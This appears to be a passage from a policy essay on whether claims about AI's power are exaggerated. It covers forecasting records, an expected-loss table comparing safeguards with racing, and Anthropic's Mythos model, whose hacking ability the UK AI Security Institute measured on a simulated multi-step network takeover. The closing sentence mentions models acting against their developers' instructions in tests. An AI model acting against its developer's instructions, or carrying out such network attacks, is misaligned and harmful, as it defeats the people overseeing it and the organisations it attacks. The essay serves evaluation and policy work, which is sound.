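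Narayanan and Kapoor worry that exaggeration will lead to drastic restrictions as well as races. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that nuclear non-proliferation was enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities from everyone would therefore need ever stronger powers, such as the power to license new models and limit open ones.

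Encryption has been cited as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But they admit that resilience requires many agencies and Congress to work together, which Washington does badly. Their argument is also compatible with laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a review on the legal site Jotwell points out.

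Some critics argue that frightening claims advertise the product. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that visions of paradise and apocalypse are both "useful for selling AI products and policies". He notes that AI companies ask for safety rules that would hinder new competitors, and that defence contractors gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that warnings of extinction make company heads look like reluctant guardians who need vast investment and little regulation.

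Lindsay expects the warnings to bring regulation that suits large companies, whereas O'Sullivan expects them to prevent regulation. Yet O'Sullivan also notes that President Biden's 2023 order imposed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models. The theory that the warnings are advertising is very hard to test if both more and less regulation count as evidence for it.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people worry about fires, but fires are still a real danger.

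### Could the deflated story be the false one?

AI researchers have a long record of promising too much. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces strong claims and bold predictions back to the field's early days, and O'Sullivan notes that since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. For a long time, people who doubted these promises were usually right.

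Some recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled general forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's 2026 survey report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

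One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions also looks doubtful. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity costs the giver money, though it isn't quite acting against one's interests.

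The sceptics have done better at predicting AI's effects on society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. Forecasts that AI would soon manipulate elections haven't come true either, according to the guide.

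The difference between AI's abilities and its effects matters for the race story, because a claim that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage is about both. For example, an AI model can win a mathematics medal without changing the balance of power.

But some effects don't have to wait for society to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a criminal can use a new model immediately, without first reorganising a company. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about the economy but not about hacking and biological weapons, where he thinks AI could quickly become dangerous.

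*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, similarly argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the group's scenario, the most important users are AI laboratories, politicians and armies, and a laboratory faces few obstacles to using its own model. However, an army that adopts AI quickly may simply make mistakes sooner.

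### Two kinds of mistake

Understating a danger delays safeguards, some of which take years to build. The AI Futures Project compares sceptics about AI with people who played down COVID-19 in early March 2020 because its spread beyond China was still unproven. It accuses these sceptics of acting as if deep uncertainty meant safety.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, made a related objection to the Nature editorial, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals test many healthy patients with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly thought the journal had no adequate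 basis for dismissing a possible AI threat to humanity as "fearmongering", though they didn't claim to know that the threat was real.

The hospital comparison leaves out the main worry of people who fear exaggeration. A heart test rarely harms a healthy patient, but a warning about AI could start a dangerous race. The losses below are invented to show how much this difference matters.

| Government's response | Loss if AI turns out weak | Loss if AI turns out powerful |
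|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 100 |
| Build safeguards | 2 | 40 |
| Race | 10 | 120 |

If AI has a 20% chance of being powerful, the expected loss is 20 for doing nothing, 9.6 for building safeguards and 32 for racing. Safeguards are better than doing nothing once that chance exceeds about 3%, which supports Price and Connelly. But racing is worse than doing nothing whatever that chance is, which supports the Nature editors.

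Anyone deciding whether to raise the alarm therefore has to guess how the government will respond. With these numbers and a 20% chance that AI is powerful, an alarm reduces the expected loss only if it is more than about 54% likely to lead to safeguards instead of a race. If the chance that AI is powerful is 50%, that threshold falls to about 34%.

People who favour racing would dispute the loss of 120. They might put it at 60 if winning the race kept powerful AI away from a hostile state. Racing would then be better than doing nothing once the chance of powerful AI exceeded 20%, although safeguards would still be better than either.

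*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily a belief in AI's power can lead to this view. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reasons. It argues that because AI is not normal, the United States and the West must keep control of its direction and not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up.

### Should people who fear AI warn governments?

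The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). He pointed out that drawing attention to a dangerous idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public, because an adversary may not know which of many public ideas is worth pursuing. The al-Qaeda memo about biological weapons is an example. People who worry about AI have long argued over whether their own warnings have the same effect.

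Elon Musk's example suggests that a warning about AI can persuade a reader to build it. In 2014, as O'Sullivan recounts, Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The next year he helped found OpenAI. In 2023 Sam Altman gave his opinion that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most alarmed writers on superintelligence, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, though Altman may have been teasing a critic.

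Governments could respond the same way. Officials who hear that superintelligence could kill everyone may remember only that it would be extremely powerful. Some advocates have therefore preferred to talk to researchers and companies, or to discuss safety without emphasising military uses.

The case for silence weakens as a technology becomes famous. Drawing attention to a danger is riskiest when few people have noticed it, and after ChatGPT no major government needed activists to point out that AI might matter. Silence would also have left officials to learn about AI from people with a commercial interest in it, as when Altman told them in 2017 about a supposed Chinese AGI project.

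Advocates still have to decide what to emphasise. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* warns about losing control of AI, but a passage Lindsay quotes describes officials who keep building because they think they will otherwise lose "catastrophically" to China. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might pause if the danger grew, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

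The scenario probably didn't give Vance that worry, since concern about China was already common in Washington. But his answer shows that a warning can reach a senior politician without weakening his reasons to race. Advocates of a pause need to explain how it could include China and how each side could check that the other is complying.

### How accurate were the claims about Mythos?

Anthropic made a dramatic claim about its Mythos model in April 2026 that can be compared with measurements. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a significant leap in hacking ability and could knock out software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on. The company concluded that the model was too dangerous for general release. Withholding it lost Anthropic some sales but also brought the company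 a great deal of publicity.

The claim of a leap has held up fairly well. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested an early version of the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first looking around the network to taking it over. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

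The claim about power plants and banks is harder to judge. In April Mythos failed the institute's other simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but by May a newer version had completed it in some attempts. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

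The cybersecurity experts who spoke to Freifeld and colleagues called fears of "unfettered hacking" overstated. The institute's results are compatible with that view, because a model can be much better than its predecessors at attacking undefended networks and still be unable to shut down a bank. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that defenders have benefited because the tools were freely available to them. But the institute's simulation required more than finding flaws, since the model had to combine many steps into a complete attack, which is harder.

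Anthropic therefore had strong evidence for its claims about Mythos's abilities but weaker evidence for its claims about the damage the model could do. Nobody could test the damage directly without attacking a real bank or power plant. The break-ins by AI agents later that summer showed that real organisations were vulnerable, but not that Mythos could have disabled critical infrastructure in April.

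The best policy response to Mythos depends on whether Anthropic exaggerated the model's power, though Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, thinks this no longer matters for policy because Mythos has already changed the political debate. If openly available models will have the same abilities within months, restricting one company's model gains only a short delay, which is useful mainly if defenders use it to repair their software. If Mythos's lead is larger, restrictions are more useful.

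Officials seem to have believed the warning, because they used it against the company that gave it. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called for companies to prove models safe before release, as drug makers must. Officials then banned Mythos in June over a weakness that Anthropic said many openly available models shared. Anthropic's commercial interests can't easily explain the ban. Here a claim about AI's power led to restrictions, which is evidence against the idea that such claims always encourage racing.

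### What might keep the stories accurate?

Independent testing has the best record of settling disputes about a technology's power. Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap, and the British tests of Mythos gave good evidence for a claim about its abilities but left a claim about its consequences untested. Testing can expose a company that exaggerates its product or a government that plays down a danger.

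Testing has practical weaknesses. Companies give the British institute access voluntarily, and a test result can become outdated within weeks. A published score could also intensify a race if it showed that two rivals were nearly level, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. And a test of what AI can do doesn't measure what happens once people use it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want better measurement of the present. Their guide describes plans to turn a project that compares AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

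Publishing a forecast's uncertainty is easy, but it doesn't help much if the stated range is wrong. In 1960, American intelligence agencies jointly forecast a range for the number of missiles the Soviet Union would have the following year, and the true number was far below it. The agencies had all made similar assumptions about Soviet intentions. A forecast is more useful if the forecasters also state their assumptions and what evidence would change their estimate.

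People disagree about whether it helps to put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no sound basis, because no similar past events or precise models exist. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war by 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore the danger. Still, a politician who hears only one of these estimates could mistake it for a measurement.

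Comparing competing estimates can help readers notice assumptions they would miss in a single report, but averaging the estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. In the dispute over the missile gap, the Army and Navy's forecasts were much closer to the truth than the Air Force's, but they were still far too high, and each service's estimate suited its own budget.

Discussion may not bring opponents to agree either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), people who were worried about AI and people who weren't spent weeks discussing each other's arguments, and both groups barely changed their minds. Competing estimates are more useful if the forecasters agree in advance on what evidence would count against each one and somebody later checks the results. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in efforts with the *AI 2027* team to identify indicators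 that could serve this purpose.

The remaining remedy is to always describe a technology's power together with who can control it and how well. No experiment has tested whether this reduces racing. The 1969 American review of biological weapons gives the idea some support, because it covered both how deadly the weapons were and how hard they were to control, but their low military value also made it easier for Nixon to give them up.

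RAND similarly argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit remains after losses from accidents and misuse. A minister who accepts this has a reason to care about safety even if he only wants to beat China.

This remedy can also backfire if a warning makes only the rival look careless, because it then becomes another argument for building the technology before the rival does. A useful report on a new model would therefore include how often it acted against its own developer's instructions in tests, as well as what a hostile government might do with it.
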